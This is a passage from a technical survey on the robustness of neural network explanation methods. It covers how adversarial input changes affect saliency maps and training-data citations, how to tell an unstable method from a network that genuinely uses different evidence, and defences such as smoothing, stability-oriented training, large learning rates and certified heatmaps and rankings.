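When slightly altering an input changes the explanation but not the prediction, the explanation method may be unreliable, or the network may have used different evidence to reach the same prediction. Most attack studies measure only how much the explanation changed, which isn't enough to distinguish these two possibilities.

### Stability as a requirement

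Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, give two reasons why similar inputs should have similar explanations. First, an explanation meant to hold around a point has to stay roughly the same near that point. Second, people use explanations to predict what the model will do next. Someone who learns that a loan model relied on income for one applicant will expect it to do so for another who earns slightly more.

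Many methods do not meet this standard. In one example, a network assigned a probability of 0.7308 to a photograph of a bull mastiff and 0.7307 to a nearly identical copy, yet the two gradient maps looked very different. LIME and SHAP gave stable scores for a linear classifier, but their scores for a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs.

Some researchers hope that stability will lead to faithfulness. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine form for "doctor" in Spanish. If all the doctors in the data are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron may respond to the profession or to the gender, and only new kinds of input can show which. This is a good reason to test a claim about a neuron on many inputs, but a weaker reason to want stable heatmaps,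 because a heatmap explains the prediction for only one input.

### When the network itself changes

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the change in the explanation under their attacks to the network, and don't conclude that the methods are broken. They point out that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered photograph. This defends the gradient only as a measure of sensitivity. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, exact gradients also highlighted a block of the image that had no bearing on the answer.

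*ExSum* (2022) makes a similar argument with a decision tree that first splits on whether the second feature is above about 3. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features. Correct explanations of the two predictions then have to differ.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, tested whether this happens in language models. They trained a network that selects about 20% of the words in a film review and then classifies the review from those words alone, so they could see its evidence without an explanation method. They then replaced words with near-synonyms, searching for versions that kept the predicted class but changed the selection as much as possible. When they changed 10% of the words, the new selection shared no words with the original in 31.8% of the reviews, even when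 synonyms counted as the same word. When they changed 20%, the figure was 50.5%.

Predicting the same class for two inputs is therefore weak evidence that a model reasoned the same way about both. As Ju and colleagues note, a two-class model that reasoned at random would still repeat its answer half the time. But their network has to make a sharp choice between words, and an ordinary network that uses every word might change how much it relies on each one more gradually.

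The explanation method can also cause instability. Subhash and colleagues note that some explanations change faster than the model's output does. LIME can give different scores for the same input when it draws new samples, even though the model hasn't changed. Instability is more reason to suspect the method when the network is smooth. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves lower bounds, based on the network's smoothness, on how reliably SHAP and several other methods give similar explanations for similar inputs.

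### The larger of two numbers

The earlier network, $f=\max(a,b)$, has a correct but unstable explanation. Its gradient is (1, 0) at (1.01, 1.00) and (0, 1) at (1.00, 1.01), although the output is the same at both points. An explanation of (0.5, 0.5) at both points would be stable but would not match the gradient at either. It would still be a fair summary of the neighbourhood, where *a* is larger at about half the points and *b* at the other half.

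SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, comes close to this summary. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, it gives (0.53, 0.47) at the first point and (0.47, 0.53) at the second. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast such averages can change. Wider noise lowers the limit, and a steeper function raises it.

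Which answer is more faithful depends on the changes that the scores are supposed to predict. The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which is based on such changes, doesn't require stability. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, provide a suitable measure, which they call infidelity:

$$\operatorname{mean}_{I}\Big[\big(I\cdot E(x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

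Here $I$ is a change to the input and $E(x)$ is the explanation. The formula averages the squared difference between the effect the scores predict and the actual effect. The table applies it to four changes of 0.1 at the point (1.01, 1.00).

| Change | Actual effect | Predicted by (1, 0) | Predicted by (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* up | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| *a* down | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
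| *b* up | +0.09 | 0 | +0.05 |
| *b* down | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Infidelity | | 0.0041 | 0.0021 |

The stable explanation has about half the infidelity of the gradient. But for changes of 0.005, the gradient predicts every effect exactly, while the stable explanation is wrong each time. For changes of 0.1, the most faithful explanation is (0.55, 0.45) at the first point and (0.45, 0.55) at the second, so here it is also fairly stable.

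Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that moderate smoothing usually improved both stability and fidelity. But smoothing can go too far, because the most stable explanation is a constant, which is useless, as both they and *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) point out.

Smoothing can also hide real behaviour. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that ReLU networks sometimes do rely on individual pixels. Methods such as Grad-CAM give smoother maps by in effect explaining a simpler substitute for the network, and the paper calls the resulting loss of faithfulness the "explanation gap". *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports no such loss when smoothing is added inside adversarially trained networks, where the maps became more stable and did about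 as well on a deletion test. But this smoothing changes the network, so the maps may be more stable because the network's behaviour is more stable.

How stable an explanation should be also depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that a developer debugging a model may want to see every pixel that affected the output, including background noise that matters for one image and not for the next. Someone who wants to learn about the subject of the images needs the evidence that the model uses consistently. They suggest that an explanation for this reader may have to be more stable than the model.

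### Four combinations

An attack can change the prediction, the explanation, both, or neither. In any of these cases, the explanation may be faithful or unfaithful.

| Prediction | Explanation | How it could be faithful | How it could be unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | The network still uses the same evidence | The method gives similar scores for any input |
| Kept | Changed | The network reaches the same answer from other evidence, as in max(*a*, *b*) | The method is erratic, as LIME is with too few samples |
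| Changed | Kept | The same features now support another class | The method missed what changed the prediction |
| Changed | Changed | The scores follow the new evidence | The scores are noise and change with every input |

Telling the two apart requires a separate test at each input. For example, in the earlier attack that moved a truck's heatmap to a cloud, a researcher could cover the cloud and then the truck, in both the original and the altered photograph, and compare the effects on the "truck" score. If covering the cloud affected the score much more in the altered photograph than in the original, the new heatmap would be at least partly right. The usual problems with deletion tests would still apply.

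### Requiring the explanation to change

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, propose a test for the cases where the prediction changes. If a small edit makes a language model change its answer, they argue, its reasoning must have changed, so a faithful explanation must change too. They call the size of this change adversarial sensitivity:

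$$d=1-\frac{\tau+1}{2},$$

where $\tau$ is a rank correlation adapted to texts with different words. A value of 0 means that the ranking stayed the same, 0.5 that the two rankings are unrelated, and 1 that the order reversed. Manna and Sett regard high sensitivity as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, and use the test mainly to reject unfaithful methods.

Manna and Sett attacked the models in three ways: replacing words with similar ones, altering characters, and changing details such as names and numbers. They tested integrated gradients with and without multiplication by the input. The table gives the results for BERT on film reviews, along with comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the output after deleting the highest-scoring words.

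| Method | Comprehensiveness | Words | Characters | Names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The gradient is far less sensitive than the other methods, but this doesn't show that it is unfaithful. A linear model can change its prediction while its gradient correctly stays the same. Sensitivity also depends on whether a method keeps the signs of its scores. Suppose two methods describe the weights of a linear model with two classes. The weights are 3, 2 and −1 for one class, and therefore −3, −2 and 1 for the other. When the prediction changes, the weights stay the same, but a method that gives signed scores for the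 predicted class reverses its ranking and gets a sensitivity of 1. A method that drops the signs, as saliency maps usually do, scores the features 3, 2 and 1 both times and gets a sensitivity of 0.

Sign reversal may explain much of the table. Values well above 0.5 mean that the order tended to reverse, as one would expect from signed scores with two classes. On AG News, which has more than two classes, sensitivity fell for every method except the gradient. Random scores would get about 0.5, far above the gradient and close to integrated gradients. A low value is therefore a reason to examine a method more closely, but a faithful method need not have high sensitivity.

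### Comparing inputs that the network treats alike

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, draw almost the opposite lesson. They still want explanations to be stable, but without blaming an explanation method for the network's weaknesses. They therefore count two inputs as similar only if they are close together and the network gives the predicted class nearly the same raw score for both. Their metric, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the explanations of such inputs, so lower is better. To find similar inputs, they train a separate generator for each image they test.

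Kiourti and colleagues compared a well-trained and a badly trained network on each of three datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. The CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. By an older sensitivity measure, integrated gradients was the least stable method on the better CIFAR-10 network but the fourth most stable on the worse one. By OSR, the methods ranked in the same order for both networks on every dataset. They conclude that OSR distinguishes a method's faults from accurate explanations of a poor model.

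The max(*a*, *b*) example is a counterexample to that conclusion. Its two points are 0.014 apart and have identical outputs, so under OSR they count as similar and the gradient counts as unstable. Yet the gradient is exact at both points, and the instability comes from the network. Two inputs can get similar outputs, or the same class, from different evidence.

The experiments also allowed the raw score to differ by up to 5. If the scores for the other classes stay the same, a fall of 5 divides the odds of the predicted class by about 150, so the network's outputs for the two images may be very different. OSR is also defined on raw explanation scores, so halving all of a method's scores would make it look twice as stable. This could partly explain why the ranking of methods was the same on every network.

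Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, while integrated gradients and gradient × input were less stable and had higher fidelity. They ask whether there is a trade-off between stability and fidelity. But their fidelity test may favour methods whose scores measure each pixel's contribution to the output, because it replaces many pixels at once (half of them, for the digits) and compares the drop in output with the sum of those pixels' scores. SmoothGrad's scores instead measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

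### Explanations as advice

Stability can also conflict with telling people how to change a decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an explanation recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that would achieve the person's goal whenever such a change is within reach. They prove that for some continuous models, no method that gives a single set of scores for each input can be recourse sensitive and also avoid sudden jumps in the scores as the input changes.

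The function $f(x)=x^2$ shows the problem. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1, can move $x$ by up to 2, and uses the sign of the score to choose a direction. Decreasing $x$ works if $x$ is at most 0.75, and increasing it works if $x$ is at least −0.75. The score must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. A continuous score must then be 0 somewhere in between, where it doesn't indicate a direction even though both directions work. SmoothGrad, for example, gives a score of $2x$, which is 0 at $x=0$.

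Fokkema and colleagues give the practical example of an automated check that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. If both are equally bright, the gradient is 0 at every pixel and the map is blank. Yet making the background lighter or darker would bring the picture closer to being accepted.

The theorem is about advice rather than faithfulness, since the exact gradient of $x^2$ is $2x$, which is stable. It also doesn't apply to every model. If the acceptable inputs form a convex region, one without dents or holes, pointing to the nearest acceptable input is both useful and stable. When the two goals conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would give up stability. They also suggest offering several options instead of a single set of scores. For max(*a*, *b*), an explanation could list every gradient within 0.1 of the input. At both points the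 list would contain (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it would be stable without averaging them into a gradient that occurs at neither point.

### Checking new citations by retraining

Retraining tests cited training examples more directly. When Ghorbani and colleagues altered the sunflower photograph, the top citations changed from sunflowers to roses. A researcher could remove those rose images from the training set, retrain the last layer and measure the change in the loss on the altered photograph. If the change matched the influence function's prediction, the new citations would be faithful for the altered photograph. Otherwise, the method would have failed.

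No published study appears to have used retraining to check influence scores after an attack on an input. Ghorbani and colleagues report how the scores changed, but not whether retraining confirmed them. Yadav and colleagues changed the model instead of the input, so their results don't answer the question either.

The new citations would probably pass the test in the flower network. Altering the photograph can't worsen the influence function's estimate of how removing a training image would change the weights, because that estimate doesn't depend on the photograph. The predicted effect on the loss should also be accurate for small weight changes, because only one layer was trained. But the network is more confident about the altered photograph, which tends to shrink all the influences, so the citations could be true but describe very small effects.

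The test is harder for a deep network trained from scratch, because the attacker designed the alteration for one set of weights, and networks trained from other random starting points may not respond to it the same way. Citations that are right for the attacked network could then fail a test that averages over many networks. Keeping the starting weights and data order fixed, as Ilyas and Engstrom do for MAGIC, would make the test fairer. Checking the second set of citations needs little extra computation, since the same retrained networks can classify both the original and the altered photograph.

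The same question arises when the training data changes. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* asks how practitioners can trust citations if altering one training example can change which examples look most influential. But altering the data can also change the true effects, and a faithful score has to change with them. For example, adding a duplicate of an influential example can change that example's leave-one-out effect.

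## Making explanations harder to manipulate

A defender can smooth the explanation, train the network so that its explanations change less, or prove a limit on how much an attacker can change them. A defence is useful only if the explanation still reflects how the model makes its predictions.

### Smoothing the explanation

SmoothGrad adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ to the input $N$ times and averages the gradients:

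$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla f(x+\epsilon_i).$$

When the gradient is averaged over noisy copies of the input, an attacker gains little by finding a point where it changes direction only in a small region, because most of the copies fall outside that region. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed a faster alternative, which computes the explanation on a copy of the network with softplus in place of every ReLU. Attackers use softplus with a large $\beta$ to stay close to the original network, but the defender wants a small $\beta$, around 1, because the bound on how far the gradient can turn is proportional to $\beta$.

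For a single layer, the two methods are almost the same. The gradient of $\max(0,z)$, where $z=w\cdot x$, is $w$ when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. Averaging over noise replaces that jump with the probability that $z$ plus the noise is positive, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. The derivative of softplus, $1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, rises in the same way. The two curves are identical if the noise follows a logistic distribution, which resembles a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about $1.7/\beta$. With weights of length 1, $\beta=1$ and normal noise with standard deviation 1.7, softplus multiplies $w$ by 0.62 at $z=0.5$ and SmoothGrad multiplies it by 0.61. At $z=-0.5$, the factors are 0.38 and 0.39. The plain gradient's factors at these two points are 1 and 0.

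Dombrowski and colleagues proved this only for one layer. In a deeper network, SmoothGrad's noise passes through all the layers together, while softplus smooths each unit separately. The heatmaps still looked similar in their experiments. Softplus needs one forward and one backward pass, and SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

Lowering $\beta$ on a manipulated photograph brought back the original heatmap for every method tested. Both kinds of smoothing also made explanations much harder, though not impossible, to manipulate when the attack targeted the smoothed explanations directly, as someone who knew about the defence would. These experiments compared heatmaps with one another and did not test whether the smoothed ones were faithful.

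There is reason to doubt it, because the softplus map is the gradient of the softplus copy, while the original network makes the prediction. At $z=0$, a ReLU outputs 0 and softplus with $\beta=1$ outputs 0.69, and such differences accumulate over the layers. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, made this replacement in trained networks and measured accuracy on photographs from ten classes. A ResNet-50 fell from 77% to 10%, no better than guessing, and a vision transformer fell from 67% to 59%. Dombrowski and colleagues' defence loses no accuracy, because the original network still makes the prediction, but a heatmap from a copy that can't classify the photographs is poor evidence of how the original does it. The copy's loss of accuracy depends on $\beta$, and a user could check how often the two networks give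 the same prediction.

SmoothGrad also describes a smoothed function, the network's average output over noisy inputs, but it takes its gradients from the original network. Sarpong and Commey point out that SmoothGrad is stable only in expectation. With 20 noisy copies of an input to a ReLU network, the average gradient still jumps whenever one copy crosses a corner in the network's function, although each jump is a twentieth as large.

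### Whether smoothing costs faithfulness

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues argue in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) that stability and faithfulness can improve together. They define robust infidelity as the worst infidelity an explanation reaches on inputs near $x$. If a model responds to changes in almost the same way at two neighbouring inputs, two very different explanations can't both predict those responses well. They prove that when an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its robust infidelity is at least the difference between the two sensitivities. Reducing the excess sensitivity therefore lowers this minimum and leaves room for a more faithful explanation. The bound imposes no constraint when the model is as sensitive as the explanation, and in that case an unstable explanation may be right.

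*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) treats a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness as something every explanation method has to manage. It shows that a faithfulness measure from Tan and Tian (2023) amounts to gradient matching when the changes to the input are Gaussian and the distance is Euclidean. Gradient matching scores an explanation by how close it is to the model's gradient. If the target is the gradient at the input, the plain gradient gets a perfect score, and any smoothing that alters it lowers the faithfulness score.

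The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because infidelity can be measured with large changes to the input, while gradient matching concerns very small ones. Smoothing can lower infidelity while making the explanation match the gradient less closely, as in the earlier example of taking the larger of two numbers.

Results also depend on the test used. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) presents MeTFA, which samples many explanations of an input and uses a statistical test to filter out unstable scores. MeTFA slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations on the usual tests but raised it substantially on "robust" versions of those tests. The paper proposed these robust versions, which favour MeTFA because they reward features that survive noise, the kind MeTFA selects. Subhash and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which averaging explanations over a region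 drastically reduced faithfulness.

### Training for stable explanations

Changing the network avoids the mismatch between the explained copy and the deployed model. The new network is smoother, so its gradient changes less when the input changes. Because the defence is part of the deployed weights, an attacker has no separate smoothing step to discover or bypass.

Some methods add a penalty on curvature to the training loss. Others train on altered images or penalise changes in the explanation. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) tests R2ET, which trains a network to keep the same features at the top of the explanation's ranking. The table shows the share of the eight highest-scoring features that stayed in the top eight under attack, for gradient explanations on three tabular datasets about income, bank customers and reoffending.

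| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 83.0% | 84.2% |
| Penalty on second derivatives | 89.6% | 81.9% | 77.2% |
| Adversarial training | 68.4% | 80.0% | 84.2% |
| R2ET | 92.1% | 80.4% | 92.0% |
| R2ET without its curvature term | 97.5% | 100.0% | 91.0% |

Adversarial training protects predictions, but it didn't make the rankings more stable on any of the three datasets. Stability for one explanation method also didn't guarantee stability for another. On the income data, for example, R2ET lowered the overlap for integrated gradients from 71.8% to 54.0%.

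*Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023) also measured faithfulness, using comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a test of how many features must be removed before the prediction changes. R2ET's explanations did about as well as those of other networks, or better. But each explanation was scored against the network it explained, so the result doesn't show that R2ET's rankings describe an ordinarily trained network. To keep the rankings closer to those of an existing network, one version of R2ET fine-tunes that network for at most ten passes over the data. Training stops early if the feature ranking drifts too far from the original or the network's performance drops too much.

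*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* measures how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on images. The smoothing in the last column is a Gaussian blur applied to an early layer's output.

| Data | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

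Adversarial training made gradient maps more stable under random noise, and the blur increased their stability further. On a deletion test, where higher scores are better, integrated gradients scored 0.42 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.49 for the other two. On the clothing images, the score fell from 0.32 to 0.31 with adversarial training and to 0.28 with the blur. The stability tests used only random noise that left the prediction unchanged, and the study included no deliberate attempts to manipulate the maps.

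Adversarial training made stability worse by another measure, relative output stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the network's outputs. Lower is better. For gradient maps on the clothing images, it rose from 11.03 to 13.12, and the blur brought it back only to 11.77. Part of this rise may occur because adversarial training makes a network's outputs change less, which can raise the ratio even if the map changes no more than before.

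In the same study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient maps from 1 to 5. Their average trust in the model's classification was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with the blur. The networks they trusted more were about ten percentage points less accurate on the two datasets in the survey. These ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

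### Large learning rates

In May 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues reported that training with larger steps gives much of this stability without extra computation. Suppose the loss near a minimum is $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$, where $h$ is its curvature and $\theta$ is the distance of a weight from the minimum. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta h$. With $h=10$, a rate of 0.1 reaches the minimum in one step, but a rate of 0.25 multiplies $\theta$ by −1.5 at each step, so the weight moves further and further from the minimum. With a flatter loss, $h=1$, both rates converge. Training with a rate close to the largest one that works, a regime called the edge of stability, can therefore settle only in flat regions.

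That argument concerns curvature with respect to the weights, and the stability of a heatmap depends on curvature with respect to the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect them by combining two earlier results. On average over the data, and under simplifying assumptions,

$$\lambda_{\max}(G_x)\ \le\ \frac{1}{c(x)}\,\operatorname{tr}(G_\theta)\ \le\ \frac{2}{c(x)\,\eta}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}(G_x)$ approximates the largest curvature with respect to the input, and $\operatorname{tr}(G_\theta)$ approximates the total curvature with respect to the weights. The factor $c(x)$ is large when the signals in each layer are large compared with the layer's weights and with how strongly the signals react to the input. The argument assumes that $c(x)$ doesn't fall as the learning rate rises, which was checked on a three-layer network for handwritten digits. The argument covers plain stochastic gradient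 descent near the end of training and doesn't extend to adaptive optimisers such as AdamW.

A larger learning rate lowers the upper limit on curvature. A network trained with a small rate could still have curvature far below its own, higher limit, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof. The experiments used a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, both trained from scratch on Imagenette. For each of 500 images, an attack tried to turn the gradient map as far as possible while keeping the outputs similar. The sensitivity in the table is the distance between the original and attacked maps after scaling each to length 1, averaged over the images. A value of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 35 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

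| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | one forward and one backward pass |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | same as ordinary |
| Smooth activation after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 | same as ordinary |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | about four times ordinary |
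| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | two forward and two backward passes |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 | two forward and two backward passes |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | same as ordinary |

Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that explicitly searches for flat regions. The large learning rate was nearly as accurate as the gradient penalty, at least as stable, and took about a quarter of the time. The improvement on the transformer was much smaller because its gradient maps were already fairly stable. A single large rate also made the transformer's training unstable, so Mehrpanah and colleagues used a rate ten times smaller for its final classification layer.

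The comparison favours the large learning rate because all the other methods used a single rate, low enough for every one of them to train, and the researchers tuned only the setting specific to each method. Adversarial training might also have done better at a higher rate. Results on other data were less impressive. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the large rate lowered sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24, while adversarial training lowered it to 0.18. For a small transformer on STL-10, which has few labelled images, the large rate lowered it only from 0.69 to 0.65.

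The explanations may also remain more sensitive than this attack showed. Mehrpanah and colleagues explained the logarithm of the predicted probability, whose second derivatives are not zero even in a ReLU network. But those derivatives contain no information about the corners of the ReLUs, which earlier attackers exploited by replacing the ReLUs with softplus. An attacker who did the same, or took more than the ten steps used here, might change the maps more.

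The comparison covers accuracy, stability, computation and the number of settings to tune, but not faithfulness. A flatter network's gradient should predict the effect of moderate changes better, since a gradient is exact only where there is no curvature. This doesn't establish that the network's map identifies the evidence behind a prediction. A deletion test or an image with a planted cue could help to settle that.

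### Why attention heatmaps don't benefit

Large learning rates often made the attention heatmaps of the same transformer less stable. Softmax attention weights add up to 1, so how much an attacker can change them depends on how concentrated they can become. Entropy measures this concentration and is highest when every patch of the image gets the same weight. If a layer can produce only nearly equal weights, no attack can change them much, but if it can put almost all the weight on one patch, an attack may be able to move that weight to another.

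If the attention scores of two patches differ by 0.1, softmax gives them weights of 0.525 and 0.475, so an attack that reverses the difference barely changes the heatmap. If larger weight matrices make every score 20 times as big, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12, and the same reversal changes the heatmap much more. Large learning rates tend to produce larger weight matrices in the attention layers, which lowers the minimum entropy that a layer's attention can reach, and flattening the loss does not prevent this.

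Mehrpanah and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing softmax with a form of attention whose weights don't have to add up to 1. The table gives the sensitivity of five attention heatmaps on Imagenette. Attention flow and rollout both trace attention across layers, and the last method in the table combines attention with gradients.

| Heatmap | Softmax, ordinary rate | Softmax, large rate | Replacement, ordinary rate | Replacement, large rate |
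|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average over layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Attention flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

With the replacement, the large rate made three of the five heatmaps more stable, which supports the explanation. But this is not yet a good defence, because four of the five were still less stable than with ordinary softmax and an ordinary rate. The gains also appeared with only one of the activation functions tested, and the replacement rules out reusing weights from existing pretrained transformers.

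Stability may be a poor goal for attention heatmaps. Under softmax and an ordinary rate, the average entropy was 5.26 out of a possible 5.27, so the layers gave almost equal weight to every patch. Such a heatmap is hard to manipulate because it contains very little information.

### Certified heatmaps

None of the defences so far is guaranteed to work against a better attack. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the result. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues, is about such certificates.

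Randomised smoothing provides such a proof for any explanation method. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, turn each heatmap into a yes-or-no map by marking the top *K* per cent of pixels as important. They add Gaussian noise to the image 100 times, explain each noisy copy and count how often each pixel is important. If a pixel gets the same answer with probability above $\tau$, that answer is certified for every change to the image with an L2 norm below

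$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. Otherwise the method abstains on that pixel.

The formula works because a small change to the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. With $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, the radius is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. A shift of 0.05 can lower the probability from 0.75 to 0.63 at worst, and a shift of 0.10 can lower it to about 0.5, where the majority could change.

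Anani and colleagues certified 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet networks. When computed on input pixels, relevance propagation and RISE, which averages the network's outputs over many randomly masked copies of the image, had the most certified pixels. The plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation had almost none. All the methods were more stable when computed at the last layer and enlarged to image size.

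They also tested whether the certified pixels for a class lay in the photograph of that class when four photographs from different classes were arranged in a grid. Gradient maps from the last layer had very high certification rates on ResNet-18 but did no better than chance on this test, because they showed nearly the same grid-like pattern for every image. Deleting their certified pixels still lowered the network's confidence sharply, probably because the deletion left artefacts. Among maps of input pixels, confidence dropped most steeply when the deleted pixels came from relevance propagation or RISE. These deletion tests compare certified maps with one another, so they don't measure how much faithfulness a map loses when it is smoothed and reduced to two values.

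A certificate covers every attack within its radius, even by an attacker who knows the defence, but the radius is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the certified L2 radius of 0.10 allows one value to change by about 25 steps out of 255, or all 150,528 values to change by about 0.07 of a step each. Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks are far outside the guarantee, since changing every value by 8 steps, as they did, gives an L2 norm about 120 times the certified radius. More noise would extend the radius, but Anani and colleagues found that most methods then had fewer certified pixels.

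The guarantee is also probabilistic, with 99.9% confidence here, and it requires 100 explanations per image. It applies to the smoothed yes-or-no map, not the original heatmap, which may explain why Sarpong and Commey still listed certifiable attribution as an open question in July 2026. Software errors can also invalidate a certificate. Brau and colleagues describe a program that certified predictions for 98.42% of handwritten digits as safe within a given radius, but researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for an even larger share of the digits.

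Earlier certificates gave one number for the whole image. According to Anani and colleagues, Levine and colleagues published the first in 2019, which gave a lower limit on top-*k* overlap for a version of SmoothGrad. *Certified Circuits* (2026) gives stability guarantees for circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour, and warns that people may mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the model. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes certifying a lower limit on faithfulness and an upper limit on instability, and relying on explanations only where both are acceptable. That would rule out the grid-like maps, provided that the measure of faithfulness doesn't wrongly rate them as faithful, as the deletion test did.

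### Certified citations

For training examples, *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, from December 2025, certifies rankings produced by TRAK. Its method, Natural W-TRAK, asks how far a TRAK score could move if the training data were slightly different. It measures the difference between two datasets by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that examples must move to turn one into the other. Moving 1% of the examples by a distance of 2 gives 0.02. If the datasets differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the score stays approximately within

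$$\text{TRAK score}\ \pm\ \varepsilon L,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the score can change. The ranking of two training examples is certified if their intervals don't overlap. Scores of 5 and 3 have a certified order if each can move by 0.5, but not if each can move by 1.5.

With ordinary Euclidean distance between the examples' features, $L$ was about 77 million for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and no pairs could be certified. $L$ was this large because the inverse matrix in TRAK's formula gives heavy weight to directions in which the features hardly vary. Natural W-TRAK measures distance with the same inverse matrix, which lowered $L$ to about one million, and the method certified 68.7% of pairs.

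The two percentages use different measures of distance, so they don't show that one method withstands the same changes better than the other. Suppose the features have a variance of 1 along one coordinate and 0.01 along another. Moving an example by 0.04 along the low-variance coordinate is a Euclidean distance of 0.04 but a natural distance of 0.4, so a budget of 0.1 allows the move under the first measure but not the second. Natural W-TRAK's percentage is better partly because the natural distance treats the most damaging changes as large. That is reasonable if real datasets seldom differ in those directions, but an attacker could choose them deliberately.

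Natural W-TRAK adds intervals to the TRAK scores without changing them, so it doesn't reduce their faithfulness. Its one check on faithfulness used a small network for handwritten digits, where removing the highest-ranked training examples raised the test loss 2.1 times as fast as removing random ones. The certified experiment used a different network, pretrained on ImageNet, and trained only its last layer, which has 5,130 weights, so the guarantee doesn't cover changes that retraining would make to earlier layers. The paper reports no attack on the certified rankings.

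One step in the algorithm also weakens the guarantee for unusual inputs. The value of $L$ grows with self-influence, which is very large for inputs unlike the training data. The algorithm caps the test input's self-influence at twice the largest value in the training set. This cap makes the intervals narrower than the theorem requires, so they may be too narrow for unusual inputs, although the paper calls the cap conservative.

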